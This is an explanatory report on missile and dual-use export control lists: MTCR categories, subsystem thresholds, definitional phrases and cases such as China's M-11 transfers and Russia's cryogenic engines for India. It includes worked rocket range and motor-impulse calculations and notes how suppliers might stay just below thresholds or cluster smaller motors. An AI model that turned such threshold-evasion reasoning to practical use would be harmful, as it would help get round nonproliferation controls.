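# Export controls on parts, subsystems and kits, and what they suggest for releasing components of AI models

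## What export control lists cover below the finished weapon

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Each government uses a control list that describes items by technical properties, such as a missile's range or a laser's output power. Anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad needs an export licence from a national authority.

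The authority's decision depends heavily on who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the goods. South Korea's rules, which its trade ministry amended with effect from September 2026, are a fair example, and *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Yulchon, describes them. Before applying for a licence, the exporter must verify the purchaser, the ultimate consignee, the end user and the intended use. If the deal later stops matching the licence, the exporter must suspend the shipment and consult the authority. The exporter must also consult the authority if a buyer asks, after delivery, for consent to resell the goods abroad.

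The European Union has a standing authorisation for eligible exports to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and a few other countries, so these shipments need no individual application. Unlisted items normally need no licence, unless the exporter knows, or has been told by the authorities, that the buyer may want them for a weapons programme.

### How governments agree the lists

If only one government restricts an export, a determined buyer may simply buy from a supplier in another country. Governments have therefore formed groups, usually called regimes, that agree on common control lists.

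The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, cruise missiles, drones and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced it in April 1987. Five of them had begun talks in 1983, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-proliferation organisation. The regime now has 35 members, including Russia and India. Its two texts are the Guidelines, which set out how a government should decide on a transfer, and the Annex, which lists the items.

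The MTCR is an association, not a treaty. It has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers, according to the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017), a guide to applying the control list. Members make all decisions by consensus and never rule on licences as a group. NTI notes that the regime has no formal means of enforcement, although the United States backs it with its own sanctions law.

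The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, with one control list for munitions and another for dual-use goods and technologies. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of its secretariat, called it the first global multilateral body on export controls in that field and counted 33 founding states in 1996. It now has 42 participating states. The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group does so for nuclear items.

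These lists bind exporters only once a government writes them into law. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries that originate in a regime with a code letter, M for the MTCR or W for Wassenaar. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission updates one common list for all EU member states, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and national authorities grant the licences. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that Norway, which is outside the EU, adopts the EU list in its own regulation.

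### Why the lists go below the missile

If export control lists covered only finished missiles, a supplier could send the rocket stages, guidance set and warhead mechanisms in separate shipments, none of which would be covered, and the buyer could assemble the missile. A buyer willing to wait longer could instead order the machine tools, special steel and a training course, and then build its own missiles until the materials ran out.

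The MTCR's list is long because it has to cover both buyers. The list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), has 20 numbered Items, three of them empty and reserved for future use. The other 17 each have five lettered divisions: A for equipment, assemblies and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

Item 3, on propulsion, shows how far below the finished weapon the controls reach. Its A entries include turbojet engines, rocket motor cases, propellant tanks and radial ball bearings. B covers production facilities and flow-forming machines, C covers the lining and insulation for motor cases, and D and E cover the related software and know-how. A buyer who could not get an engine would therefore face controls under the same Item when ordering the means to make one.

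The levels that recur across the lists are these:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System | A complete weapon or vehicle | Ballistic missile, space launch vehicle, cruise missile |
| Complete subsystem | A major working unit of a missile, listed in its own right | Rocket stage, re-entry vehicle, guidance system |
| Component | An assembled element, useful only together with a larger item | Car engine, transmission, battery |
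| Part | A single element that does not normally come apart without damage | Screw, spring, wire |
| Material | A substance from which a maker forms or fuels the item | Maraging steel, propellant oxidiser |
| Production equipment | Tooling and machinery for developing or making the item | Mould, die, alignment mechanism |
| Software | Programs for using, making or designing the item | Program that runs a missile production facility |
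| Technology | Specific information for developing, producing or using the item | Blueprint, training, consulting |

The Annex uses the words "component" and "part" without defining either. United States rules define both. *Complete list of Key terms used in the CCL Order of Review*, a glossary from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers dual-use controls, explains them with household machines. (The CCL is the Commerce Control List, the American dual-use list.) A car's engine, transmission and battery are components because each is an assembly that is useful only in conjunction with the finished product, or "end item". A major component is one without which the end item is inoperable, and a minor component is an assembled element of a major one. The car example is a little looser than the definition of a major component, since BIS adds that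 a car lacking one of the three might merely work less well.

Parts are the level below components. A part is a single unassembled element that can't normally be taken apart without destroying it or spoiling its use. Screws, bolts, washers, springs and wire are standard examples.

An accessory, or attachment (BIS treats the two terms as synonyms), differs from a part or a component because the machine runs without it. A riding lawnmower still cuts without its grass bag or the canopy that shades the driver, so both are accessories. The engine is a component because the mower needs it, while a bolt is a part because of how it is built, however much the mower needs it.

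A list cannot name every part, so American lists also contain catch-all paragraphs, which control unnamed parts and components because they are "specially designed" for a named item. One such paragraph covers parts for military aircraft. How much it covers depends on the meaning of "specially designed", which the MTCR and United States law define differently.

Technology is the broadest level. The Annex defines it as specific information required for the development, production or use of a product. This includes technical data, such as plans, formulae, algorithms and manuals, and technical assistance, such as instruction, skills and consulting. An engineer who teaches a course abroad may therefore need a licence even though no object crosses a border. The Annex excludes basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Approval to export an item also covers the minimum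 technology that the same user needs to install, operate, maintain or repair it. A similar allowance applies to software, but never to source code.

### Category I, Category II and the presumption of denial

The MTCR divides its Annex into two tiers. Category I consists of Items 1 and 2. Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Those figures date from a 1985 interim agreement, where the founding governments used them, according to NTI, to define a nuclear-capable missile. Item 2 covers complete subsystems for such vehicles, some with their own thresholds. Category II covers everything else in the Annex.

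For the threshold, range means the greatest distance the vehicle's design allows with full tanks, regardless of limits imposed by its operator or data link. A drone that can be steered only within 100 kilometres is still assessed by how far its fuel would carry it. Governments must also consider that a missile can trade range for payload. One that carries 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres, say, might carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres, which would meet the threshold.

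The Guidelines, reprinted in the U.S. Government handbook, prescribe "a strong presumption to deny" transfers of Category I items, regardless of their purpose. This is weaker than a ban, because the decision belongs to the exporting government, which may approve a transfer on rare occasions. To do so, it must obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government about use and retransfer, and must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is put only to its stated use.

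The Guidelines are stricter about Category I production facilities than about the missiles they make. Until further notice, members may not authorise any transfer of these facilities. The Guidelines do not give a reason, but it is presumably that a factory would let the recipient keep making missiles. The United States kept this exclusion when it loosened other parts of its policy. *White House Updates Missile Technology Nonproliferation Policies* (Petersen, 2025) reports that a presidential memorandum of January 2025 told American agencies to be more flexible about Category I military missiles, drones and space launch vehicles for partners with strong export controls. The memorandum still ruled out transfers of complete facilities that would let the recipient produce Category I systems independently.

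Category II items carry no general presumption of denial. A government assesses each application individually, considering factors such as the recipient's missile and space programmes, the stated end use, and how much the transfer could add to a delivery system. If it judges that the buyer intends to use an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies to Category II items too, and even to missiles that the Annex does not list.

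Sensitivity decides the tier, and some subsystems rank above some whole missiles. Complete rockets with a range of 300 kilometres but a lighter payload belong to Category II, while some software and technology belongs to Category I. A system that includes a Category I item also becomes Category I, except where the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated".

### The lists in late 2026

The MTCR's list has hardly changed in the past few years. The MTCR's website (2024) lists an update of 25 April 2024 as the current version. According to NTI, that update changed only a technical note in entry 6.C.8, which covers maraging steel, a high-strength steel. An Annex text dated 14 March 2024 marks a change in the same entry, so the two dates very probably belong to one revision.

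The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists still change every year. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, the latest with a published outcome, members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

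The statement names no new field of technology, probably because the consensus rule lets any one member block an addition. Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission was more cautious in a January 2024 White Paper, which referred to reports that Russia was blocking controls on emerging technologies. Amendments and removals still pass, so Helder's claim can only apply to new controls. Russia has the same veto power in the MTCR, but these accounts concern Wassenaar.

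The impasse was a legal problem for the EU because its list may reflect only commitments that member states have accepted under the regimes or through treaties. The White Paper proposed that member states confirm among themselves the commitments that the regimes' full membership could not adopt, and that the Commission then add the items to the list. Member states confirmed these commitments in May 2025, and the November update added the first EU-only entries, in a new "500 series". These entries covered quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025).

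A second batch took effect on 20 November 2026, with much the same layers as the missile list. National Law Review describes new controls on a further band of data-centre chips, defined by peak computing power, both in total and relative to chip area. The controls also cover computers, assemblies and components that contain the chips, the masks that print their circuits, several kinds of chipmaking machine, and software specially designed to develop or produce those machines. The part of the update that comes from the regimes draws on Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. The MTCR is not among them, which is consistent with its Annex being unchanged.

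Individual governments have also added items of their own. New Zealand, for example, introduced national controls on materials processing, electronics and computers in October 2025 (European Studies Unit newsletter, 2025). A component may therefore need a licence in one Wassenaar state but not in another. EU law partly addresses this problem among member states. The Commission published a compilation of their national lists in July 2026, and any member state may now require its own exporters to seek authorisation for items on another's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

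## Complete subsystems controlled as items in their own right

Item 2 of the MTCR Annex lists six kinds of complete subsystem. Like the complete missiles in Item 1, they belong to Category I, so their export faces a strong presumption of denial. Each entry covers subsystems "usable in" an Item 1 vehicle, meaning any subsystem suitable for one, whatever its maker intended. A licensing officer must therefore first know which vehicles Item 1 covers.

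### When a rocket reaches the Item 1 threshold

The Item 1 threshold is a payload of 500 kilograms carried to 300 kilometres. For a missile whose re-entry vehicle separates in flight, payload under the MTCR Annex includes the whole re-entry vehicle, its guidance equipment, any decoys and the mechanisms that arm and fire the weapon. A 420-kilogram warhead inside a 100-kilogram re-entry vehicle therefore makes a payload of 520 kilograms.

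A simplified calculation shows how far a missile can trade range for payload. It ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn:

speed at burnout = 9.81 × specific impulse × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

range = speed² ÷ 9.81

Specific impulse measures how efficiently a propellant produces thrust. At 250 seconds, a kilogram of propellant can produce a thrust equal to its own weight for 250 seconds. Take an invented rocket with 200 kilograms of structure, 900 kilograms of propellant and a specific impulse of 250 seconds:

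| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass at burnout | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 1,900 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,574 m/s | 253 km |
| 500 kg | 1,600 kg | 700 kg | 2,027 m/s | 419 km |
| 300 kg | 1,400 kg | 500 kg | 2,525 m/s | 650 km |

This rocket belongs in Category I because it easily passes the 300-kilometre range threshold with a lighter load, even though its maker could truthfully advertise it as carrying 800 kilograms to 250 kilometres. The U.S. Government handbook similarly warns that a space launcher specified to put satellites of less than 500 kilograms into orbit might well send more than 500 kilograms beyond 300 kilometres.

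Rockets and drones that reach 300 kilometres but can't carry 500 kilograms that far go into Item 19, in Category II. Item 19 also includes drones that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and that carry, or are built to carry, an aerosol sprayer holding more than 20 litres. These drones are controlled whatever their range or payload, presumably because a small amount of a chemical or biological agent can do great harm.

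### The six entries in Item 2

| Subsystem | What it does | Threshold, beyond suiting an Item 1 vehicle | Uses that may move it to Category II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket stage | Propels the missile for part of its flight | None | None |
| Re-entry vehicle | Protects the payload on its way down through the atmosphere | None | Non-weapon payloads |
| Rocket motor or engine | Produces thrust | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Small liquid-fuelled engines for satellites |
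| Guidance set | Works out position and velocity, and corrects the course | Error of 3.33% of range or less | Crewed aircraft, or missiles with a range under 300 km |
| Thrust vector control | Steers by redirecting the exhaust | None | Rockets outside Item 1 |
| Safing, arming, fuzing and firing mechanism | Keeps the warhead safe until it should detonate | None | Systems outside Item 1 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Complete Subsystems*, a chapter from an older edition of the American handbook, describes what each of these looks like and how it is shipped. A stage consists of structure, a motor or engine, propellant and part of a control system. Solid-fuelled stages are shipped full of propellant and should carry explosives markings. Liquid-fuelled stages are shipped empty, so they may travel as routine hardware without a warning label.

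The control-list entry for re-entry vehicles also covers their heat shields, heat sinks and electronics, which are components rather than complete subsystems. Re-entry vehicles meet the atmosphere at between Mach 2 and Mach 20, depending on the missile's range. Below a range of about 1,000 kilometres, a simple steel skin can absorb the heat, so the maker of a short-range missile may not need the ceramic or ablative shields that the entry lists. The electronics are hard to identify at a border because they differ from commercial equipment mainly in their resistance to radiation, heat and vibration, which an inspector usually can't see.

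A guidance set falls under Item 2 if its error is 3.33% of its range or less. The error is the radius of a circle, centred on the target, within which half the payloads land. The limit allows a radius of 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres, and about 33 kilometres at a range of 1,000. This is a loose standard, so it covers crude guidance sets as well as precise ones. Without a further control, a supplier could sell a set with an error of 4% and improve it later by sending new software. The Annex therefore also lists software specially designed or modified to bring a guidance set within the limit.

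The Annex sets no performance figure for thrust vector control. It lists five methods, from flexible nozzles to vanes in the exhaust, and the control applies whichever one a maker uses. Advanced fighter aircraft and spacecraft use the same technology.

Arming and firing mechanisms fit the idea of a complete subsystem least well. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, nobody obtains them as a single unit. The missile's maker assembles them from timers, accelerometers, barometric switches and high-voltage capacitors, so an officer looking for the subsystem may see only its parts. Some of this technology is common in mining and demolition.

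The main figures, 3.33% and 1.1 million newton-seconds, are the same in the older edition. Members do revise the text around them. At a plenary in Auckland in October 2019, they changed the description of thrust vector control and some accuracy parameters for guidance and navigation systems, as Murphy (2019) reported on the regime's website.

### Total impulse and the lower tier in Item 20

Total impulse is the thrust of a motor added up over the time that it burns. For a solid-fuelled motor, it follows from the amount and quality of the propellant:

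total impulse = propellant mass × 9.81 × specific impulse

Item 2 covers motors of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Item 20, in Category II, covers those from 841,000 up to that figure. With a specific impulse of 250 seconds, the results are:

| Propellant | Total impulse | Where the motor belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 340 kg | 833,850 N·s | Below both Items |
| 400 kg | 981,000 N·s | Item 20, Category II |
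| 440 kg | 1,079,100 N·s | Item 20, Category II |
| 450 kg | 1,103,625 N·s | Item 2, Category I |

The boundary is about 449 kilograms of propellant. The older handbook gives the requirement as roughly 450 kilograms and describes a motor of that size as about 4 metres long and half a metre across.

A threshold this sharp gives suppliers a reason to stay just below it. A motor with 440 kilograms of propellant is nearly as useful as one with 450, yet it is not subject to the general presumption of denial. According to the handbook chapter, clusters or successive stages of smaller motors can do the work of one large motor, so a buyer who needs more thrust can combine several. Two of the 440-kilogram motors together provide almost 2.2 million newton-seconds.

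A small change to the propellant has the opposite effect. If the maker raises the specific impulse from 250 to 255 seconds, the 440-kilogram motor reaches 1,100,682 newton-seconds and moves into Category I, though it looks the same from the outside.

The undersized motor still needs a licence under Item 20, which limits the damage. The entry for rocket stages limits it further because it sets no minimum impulse. If the supplier builds the 440-kilogram motor into a stage usable in an Item 1 missile, the stage is in Category I whatever its impulse. The supplier therefore benefits from the lower tier only by selling the motor on its own and leaving the buyer to build the stage.

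Liquid-fuelled engines need a different test because they hold no propellant of their own. The Annex classifies each engine by the propulsion system, including the tanks, for which it was designed or modified. Two similar engines can therefore fall into different tiers if one was designed for much larger tanks than the other.

### Exceptions for stated uses, and the rule on factories

For four of the six subsystems, a government may treat an export as Category II if the item is for one of the less sensitive uses in the table above and the export is subject to end-use statements and quantity limits appropriate to that use. An end-use statement is a declaration of what the buyer will do with the item, and the quantity limit is a check on whether the declaration is plausible. A company that orders guidance sets for 20 aircraft might need a few spares, but it does not need 60 sets. The Annex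 lets the licensing government set the limit.

The same terms apply to small engines that move a satellite to its final orbit or keep it there, if their vacuum thrust is no more than 1 kilonewton. The older edition of the handbook defined these engines by two design measures, nozzle throat width and combustion chamber pressure, which members have since replaced with this single measure of performance. Stages and solid-fuelled motors have no exception. Software for the excepted subsystems can also move to Category II, but the Annex requires only end-use statements for it and sets no quantity limit, probably because a buyer with one copy can make more.

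Factories get no such allowance, because the Guidelines' ban on transferring Category I production facilities covers plants for subsystems as well as plants for missiles. The impulse threshold therefore matters even more for a factory than for a motor. A government may not authorise the export of a plant specially designed to make motors of 1.11 million newton-seconds, but it can decide on the merits whether to export a plant for motors of 1.05 million newton-seconds, which falls under Item 20.

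The ban also depends on what counts as a facility. The Annex defines a production facility as production equipment and its software "integrated into installations". Individual moulds, jigs and test rigs for Item 2 subsystems are also in Category I, but on this wording they face only the strong presumption of denial. A supplier barred from exporting a factory might still, on rare occasions, get permission to export some of its machines.

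### China's M-11 transfers to Pakistan

The United States judged that the M-11, a Chinese short-range ballistic missile, met the Item 1 threshold, which made it a Category I system. For most of the 1990s American officials disagreed about whether China had supplied Pakistan with complete missiles or only with parts and technology. The answer mattered because American law prescribes different sanctions for the two categories.

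According to Kan (2001), *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a briefing for Congress, the United States first imposed sanctions in June 1991, over M-11 technology, and waived them in March 1992. It imposed sanctions again in August 1993, over a shipment that officials dated to November 1992.

In this second decision, Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state responsible, found the evidence of a Category II transfer unambiguous but the evidence of a Category I transfer ambiguous, according to *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal* (Scherr and Dybvik, 1993). She told reporters that conclusive evidence of an M-11 in Pakistan would have led to the more serious Category I finding. Michael McCurry, the State Department's spokesman, said that the law left no latitude over sanctions once the evidence was sufficient. In practice, the government's discretion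 therefore lay in deciding what the evidence proved.

The Category II sanctions had a nominal term of two years. They denied new export licences for Annex items, and related government contracts, to Pakistan's defence ministry and ten Chinese entities. Scherr and Dybvik report an official estimate that the sanctions would affect trade with China worth $400 million to $500 million a year, mainly in satellites and satellite technology. Category I sanctions would also have covered Chinese exports to the United States.

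Some analysts had also wondered whether China had modified the missiles to keep them outside the MTCR's limits, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. China accepted the trade-off rule in an October 1994 agreement with the United States. In return for a waiver of the 1993 sanctions, it agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that this test applies whatever combination of range and payload the maker has demonstrated or advertised.

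The evidence that China had supplied complete missiles grew stronger. Gordon Oehler, former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told the Senate in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992. The CIA publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s from China. According to Kan, the State Department replied five days later that it required a "high standard of evidence" and had still not decided that Category I sanctions were warranted.

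It made the finding on 21 November 2000 and waived the sanctions on China the same day, in exchange for a new Chinese promise not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable missiles. The public wording did not make fully clear what China had sent. In the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000), the department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, describes Category I items as complete missiles, their major subsystems or their production facilities. The Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* takes this to mean complete missile systems, which is narrower than what he said. The CIA's statement is better evidence that whole missiles reached Pakistan than the legal finding is.

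The announcement also shows that Category I transfers drew heavier penalties than Category II transfers, because the United States penalised Pakistan for the first and Iran for the second at the same time. For two years it denied Pakistan's defence ministry and space agency all new licences for goods under Commerce or State Department control and all new American government contracts. It also barred imports of the defence ministry's products. It denied the Iranian entities only licences and contracts for Annex items. Boucher conceded that the economic effect would be very limited, because earlier sanctions already imposed much the same restrictions.

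Listing components let the United States penalise the 1992 shipment while it was still unsure whether the crates held missiles. The drawback is that the lesser category gave an administration with commercial interests in China an easier finding to make. Kan reports that some critics thought officials had avoided determining whether complete missiles were transferred.

The 1994 promise also covered only missiles, not the means of making them. American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile plant in Pakistan, where construction had allegedly begun in 1995. Analysts disagreed about whether the plant would produce complete copies of the M-11 or only major components. By late 2000, according to the CIA director's reports, Chinese entities were giving Pakistan significant help with serial production of solid-fuelled missiles.

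### Russia's cryogenic engines for India

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which are stored at about −253°C and −183°C. India's space agency, ISRO, wanted such an engine for the upper stage of a rocket that would carry heavy communications satellites. It arranged to buy two engines and the technology for making them from Glavkosmos, a Soviet, later Russian, space organisation.

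On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations for the transfer of rocket engine technology. The sanctions included a ban on all licensed American exports to them and all imports from them, according to the State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). The breadth of the ban suggests that Washington treated the technology as Category I. Other MTCR members had also concluded that the sale broke the Guidelines, according to a briefing reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

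Critics of the sanctions have argued that the engine was useless as a weapon because, as The Wire points out, fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days, while armed forces need missiles they can fire at short notice. This is a good argument about the engine's likely use, but Item 2 sets a technical test. FlightGlobal gives the engine's thrust as 76 kilonewtons, and at that thrust it exceeds 1.1 million newton-seconds after about 15 seconds. S. Chandrashekhar, then an ISRO official, also thought that the deal "clearly violated" the MTCR and made sanctions inevitable, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

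The Guidelines do leave room for the Indian side of the argument, since their stated aim is not to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. The dispute was over the word "could", which the American government took to refer to what the technology made possible and its critics took to refer to what India was likely to do.

Under a compromise the United States and Russia reached in July 1993, Russia could still ship some engines but would withhold the know-how and equipment that would let India apply the technology widely to military purposes (Los Angeles Times, 1993). One official told the newspaper that the engines were a small part of the contract and might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each without the technology. The revised contract provided two mock-ups for ground tests and seven engines for flight, according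 to FlightGlobal.

The seven engines were themselves Category I items. The compromise allowed India to receive them but not the means to make more, which is consistent with the stricter rule on production facilities. India could use each engine only once, so after seven flights it would have to buy more or build its own.

How much technology Russia withheld is uncertain. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists claimed their colleagues had already obtained drawings of the engine. Frontline's *Russian route* describes the engine India eventually flew as an indigenous version of Russian technology acquired in 1995. ISRO may well have had useful documents without the production skills that would have come with the original contract.

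India's government then approved a project to build its own cryogenic stage, at a cost of about $108 million, and told parliament that tests would happen by the end of 1998 (*India Boasts Capability*, The Moscow Times). The stage did not fly until 2010, when a turbopump failed and the engine stopped after two seconds, according to Davis (2014). A launch with a Russian engine eight months later also failed, after electrical pins snapped at the base of the third stage.

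The Indian stage first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, placing a 1,982-kilogram satellite in its planned transfer orbit, according to the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), a record of the government's reply to parliament. ISRO later developed a different cryogenic stage, the C25, for its heavier GSLV MkIII rocket, and ISRO (2017) reported a successful 50-second ground test in January 2017.

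The restrictions probably delayed India by some years but did not stop it from mastering the engine. No one can say how many of the twenty years were due to the missing technology and how many to the ordinary difficulty of the engineering. If The Wire is right that the technology is poorly suited to missiles, the delay may not have held back any missile.

### How the United States reinterpreted the threshold for large drones

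Item 1 names reconnaissance drones, and many large surveillance drones exceed its threshold. The U.S. Government handbook describes some with take-off weights of 2,500 to 12,500 kilograms that can fly for 24 to 48 hours. Until 2020, the United States therefore applied the strong presumption of denial to their export, even to allies.

In July 2020 the White House announced that it would treat Item 1 drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to Category II. It relied on the discretion that the Guidelines leave to each government, since the Annex contains no such speed limit. According to the handbook, drones other than cruise missiles tend to fly at 360 to 640 kilometres per hour, so most large surveillance and strike drones qualified for this treatment.

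The State Department went further in September 2025, when it announced that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. The presidential memorandum of January 2025 had already called for more flexibility.

The case for the change is reasonable. A surveillance drone returns after its mission and is more like an aeroplane than a missile. The handbook also lists China, Israel and Pakistan as producers, and none of them is a member of the MTCR, so a buyer refused by the United States may simply buy elsewhere. But the same handbook warns that a drone converted to carry a warhead to a target is in effect a cruise missile for that mission.

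The reinterpretation is also hard to reconcile with the American position on the M-11. In 1994 the United States insisted that only a missile's inherent capability mattered, whatever its maker had advertised. For drones it now gives weight to speed and customary use, although the threshold in the Annex is still a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres.

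## "Specially designed", "designed or modified" and "usable in"

Most entries in the MTCR Annex cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for a missile, "designed or modified" for one, or "usable in" one. The choice of phrase often determines whether a part needs a licence, because many missile parts would also work in an aircraft, a satellite or a chemical plant.

### The three phrases, from narrowest to widest

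"Specially designed" is the narrowest of the three terms. It describes an item whose development gave it unique properties that distinguish it for certain predetermined purposes. The MTCR's examples rule out a second use, which the definition alone might allow. Equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use, and a machine is specially designed to produce one type of component only if it can't produce other types.

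"Designed or modified" covers an item whose development or later modification made it fit for a particular application, even if it has other applications too. The Annex's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile. The pump also works with corrosive fluids other than propellants, so it is not "specially designed", but it is still "designed or modified".

"Usable in" is the widest of the three terms, and the Annex gives "usable for", "usable as" and "capable of" the same meaning. An item only has to suit the purpose, even if nobody configured, modified or specified it for a missile. The Annex's example is any memory circuit built to a military specification, since it could operate in a guidance system.

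Suppose a firm develops a valve for the propellant line of an Item 1 missile and gives it fittings that match nothing else. All three phrases cover this valve. If the firm chooses standard fittings instead, a chemical plant could use the valve for acid, so it is no longer specially designed for the missile. Now suppose the firm developed the valve for chemical plants and a missile maker finds that it works unaltered. Only "usable in" covers this valve. If the missile maker asks for different seals and the firm fits them, "designed or modified" covers it too.

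| History of the valve | Specially designed | Designed or modified | Usable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed for the missile, fits nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developed for the missile, also works in a chemical plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developed for chemical plants, then given new seals for the missile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developed for chemical plants, works in the missile unaltered | No | No | Yes |

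The valves in the second and last rows could be physically identical. An inspector would need the firm's drawings, orders and letters to tell which one was "designed or modified" for a missile.

Entries often combine these phrases. The one for propellant control systems covers systems that are "usable in" an Item 1 vehicle and "designed or modified" to withstand vibration above 10 times the acceleration of gravity, along with their "specially designed" components. A note excludes servo valves unless they are designed for at least 24 litres per minute at about 70 times atmospheric pressure and respond in under 100 milliseconds. The note only narrows the entry, so a valve shipped alone must still be "specially designed", and one that also suits a chemical plant is probably not controlled even if it meets every figure. Servo valves for flight controls have their own entry, which says "designed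 or modified", so a second use does not exempt them.

### Which items get which phrase

| Phrase | Typical items in the Annex |
|---|---|
| Usable in | Complete subsystems, motor cases, staging mechanisms, precise gyroscopes, maraging steel |
| Designed or modified | Flight control systems, radar, onboard computers, launch equipment |
| Specially designed | Production facilities, propellant tanks, electrical connectors between stages, unnamed components of ramjets and gyroscopes |
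| No linking phrase | Radial ball bearings and isostatic presses, which the Annex describes by size and performance |

The Annex does not explain this pattern, but a likely reason is that a broad phrase does little harm when something else keeps the entry narrow. Few buyers outside rocketry want a complete rocket stage, so "usable in" brings little ordinary trade under control. The phrase also prevents a supplier from avoiding control by arguing that the stage was meant for a weather rocket. Gyroscopes have many civil buyers, but the Annex limits that entry to those that drift by less than half a degree per hour.

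An entry for "specially designed components" usually doesn't name the components or specify their dimensions or performance. For a ramjet, for example, it covers every component specially designed for the engine. If the phrase were "usable in", the entry would also cover bolts and wiring that the engine's maker buys from a catalogue.

The entry for bulk insulation material supports this explanation. Insulation is on the list if it is usable for the cases of the large solid-fuelled motors in Item 2, but insulation for the smaller motors in Item 20 must be specially designed. The material may be the same, so the difference presumably reflects how sensitive the motor is. The drafters were not fully consistent, however, because the list applies "usable in" to the motor cases for both sizes of motor.

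The ban on transferring Category I production facilities covers only those "specially designed" for Category I missiles and subsystems, which, read literally, leaves out a plant that could also make something else. The drafters may have accepted this gap because the ban allows no exceptions. They partly closed it by listing some versatile machines separately. Flow-forming machines, which shape metal into tubes and casings, need only be usable in producing parts such as motor cases to be controlled, provided they can take computer control and coordinate more than two axes.

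For software, the Annex mostly uses the phrase "specially designed or modified", and it defines modified software as software that someone has intentionally changed to fit a purpose, even if it also suits other purposes. A firm that adapts an existing program to a missile plant therefore needs a licence even if the program still runs a car plant. A program that the firm wrote from scratch for both plants is harder to classify, because it has a second use, so it is not specially designed, and nobody has modified it. A licensing officer would probably look for an earlier version that the firm had adapted.

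"Specially designed" also appears in exemptions, where a strict reading widens the control. The entry for accelerometers exempts those specially designed as sensors for drilling wells. Under the MTCR's definition, a drilling sensor that could also guide a missile is not exempt.

### The nuclear phrase and the undefined Wassenaar phrase

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list uses "especially designed or prepared", a phrase from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In a memorandum published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a supplier government says it will provide equipment or material especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under IAEA safeguards. The list is called the trigger list because exporting anything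 on it triggers this condition. The Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers that maintains a trigger list under the treaty, issued a new consolidated edition of its list on 21 November 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025).

The word "prepared" matters for goods that began as ordinary stock. If a supplier cleans, coats and tests a standard valve for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, it has arguably prepared the valve for enrichment, even though the valve was not designed for it. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" also does not itself require that an item have no other use, so it is closer to the MTCR's "designed or modified" than to its "specially designed", despite the similar sound. The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses a wider term in its policy of restraint, which covers sensitive facilities, equipment, technology and material "usable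 for" nuclear weapons.

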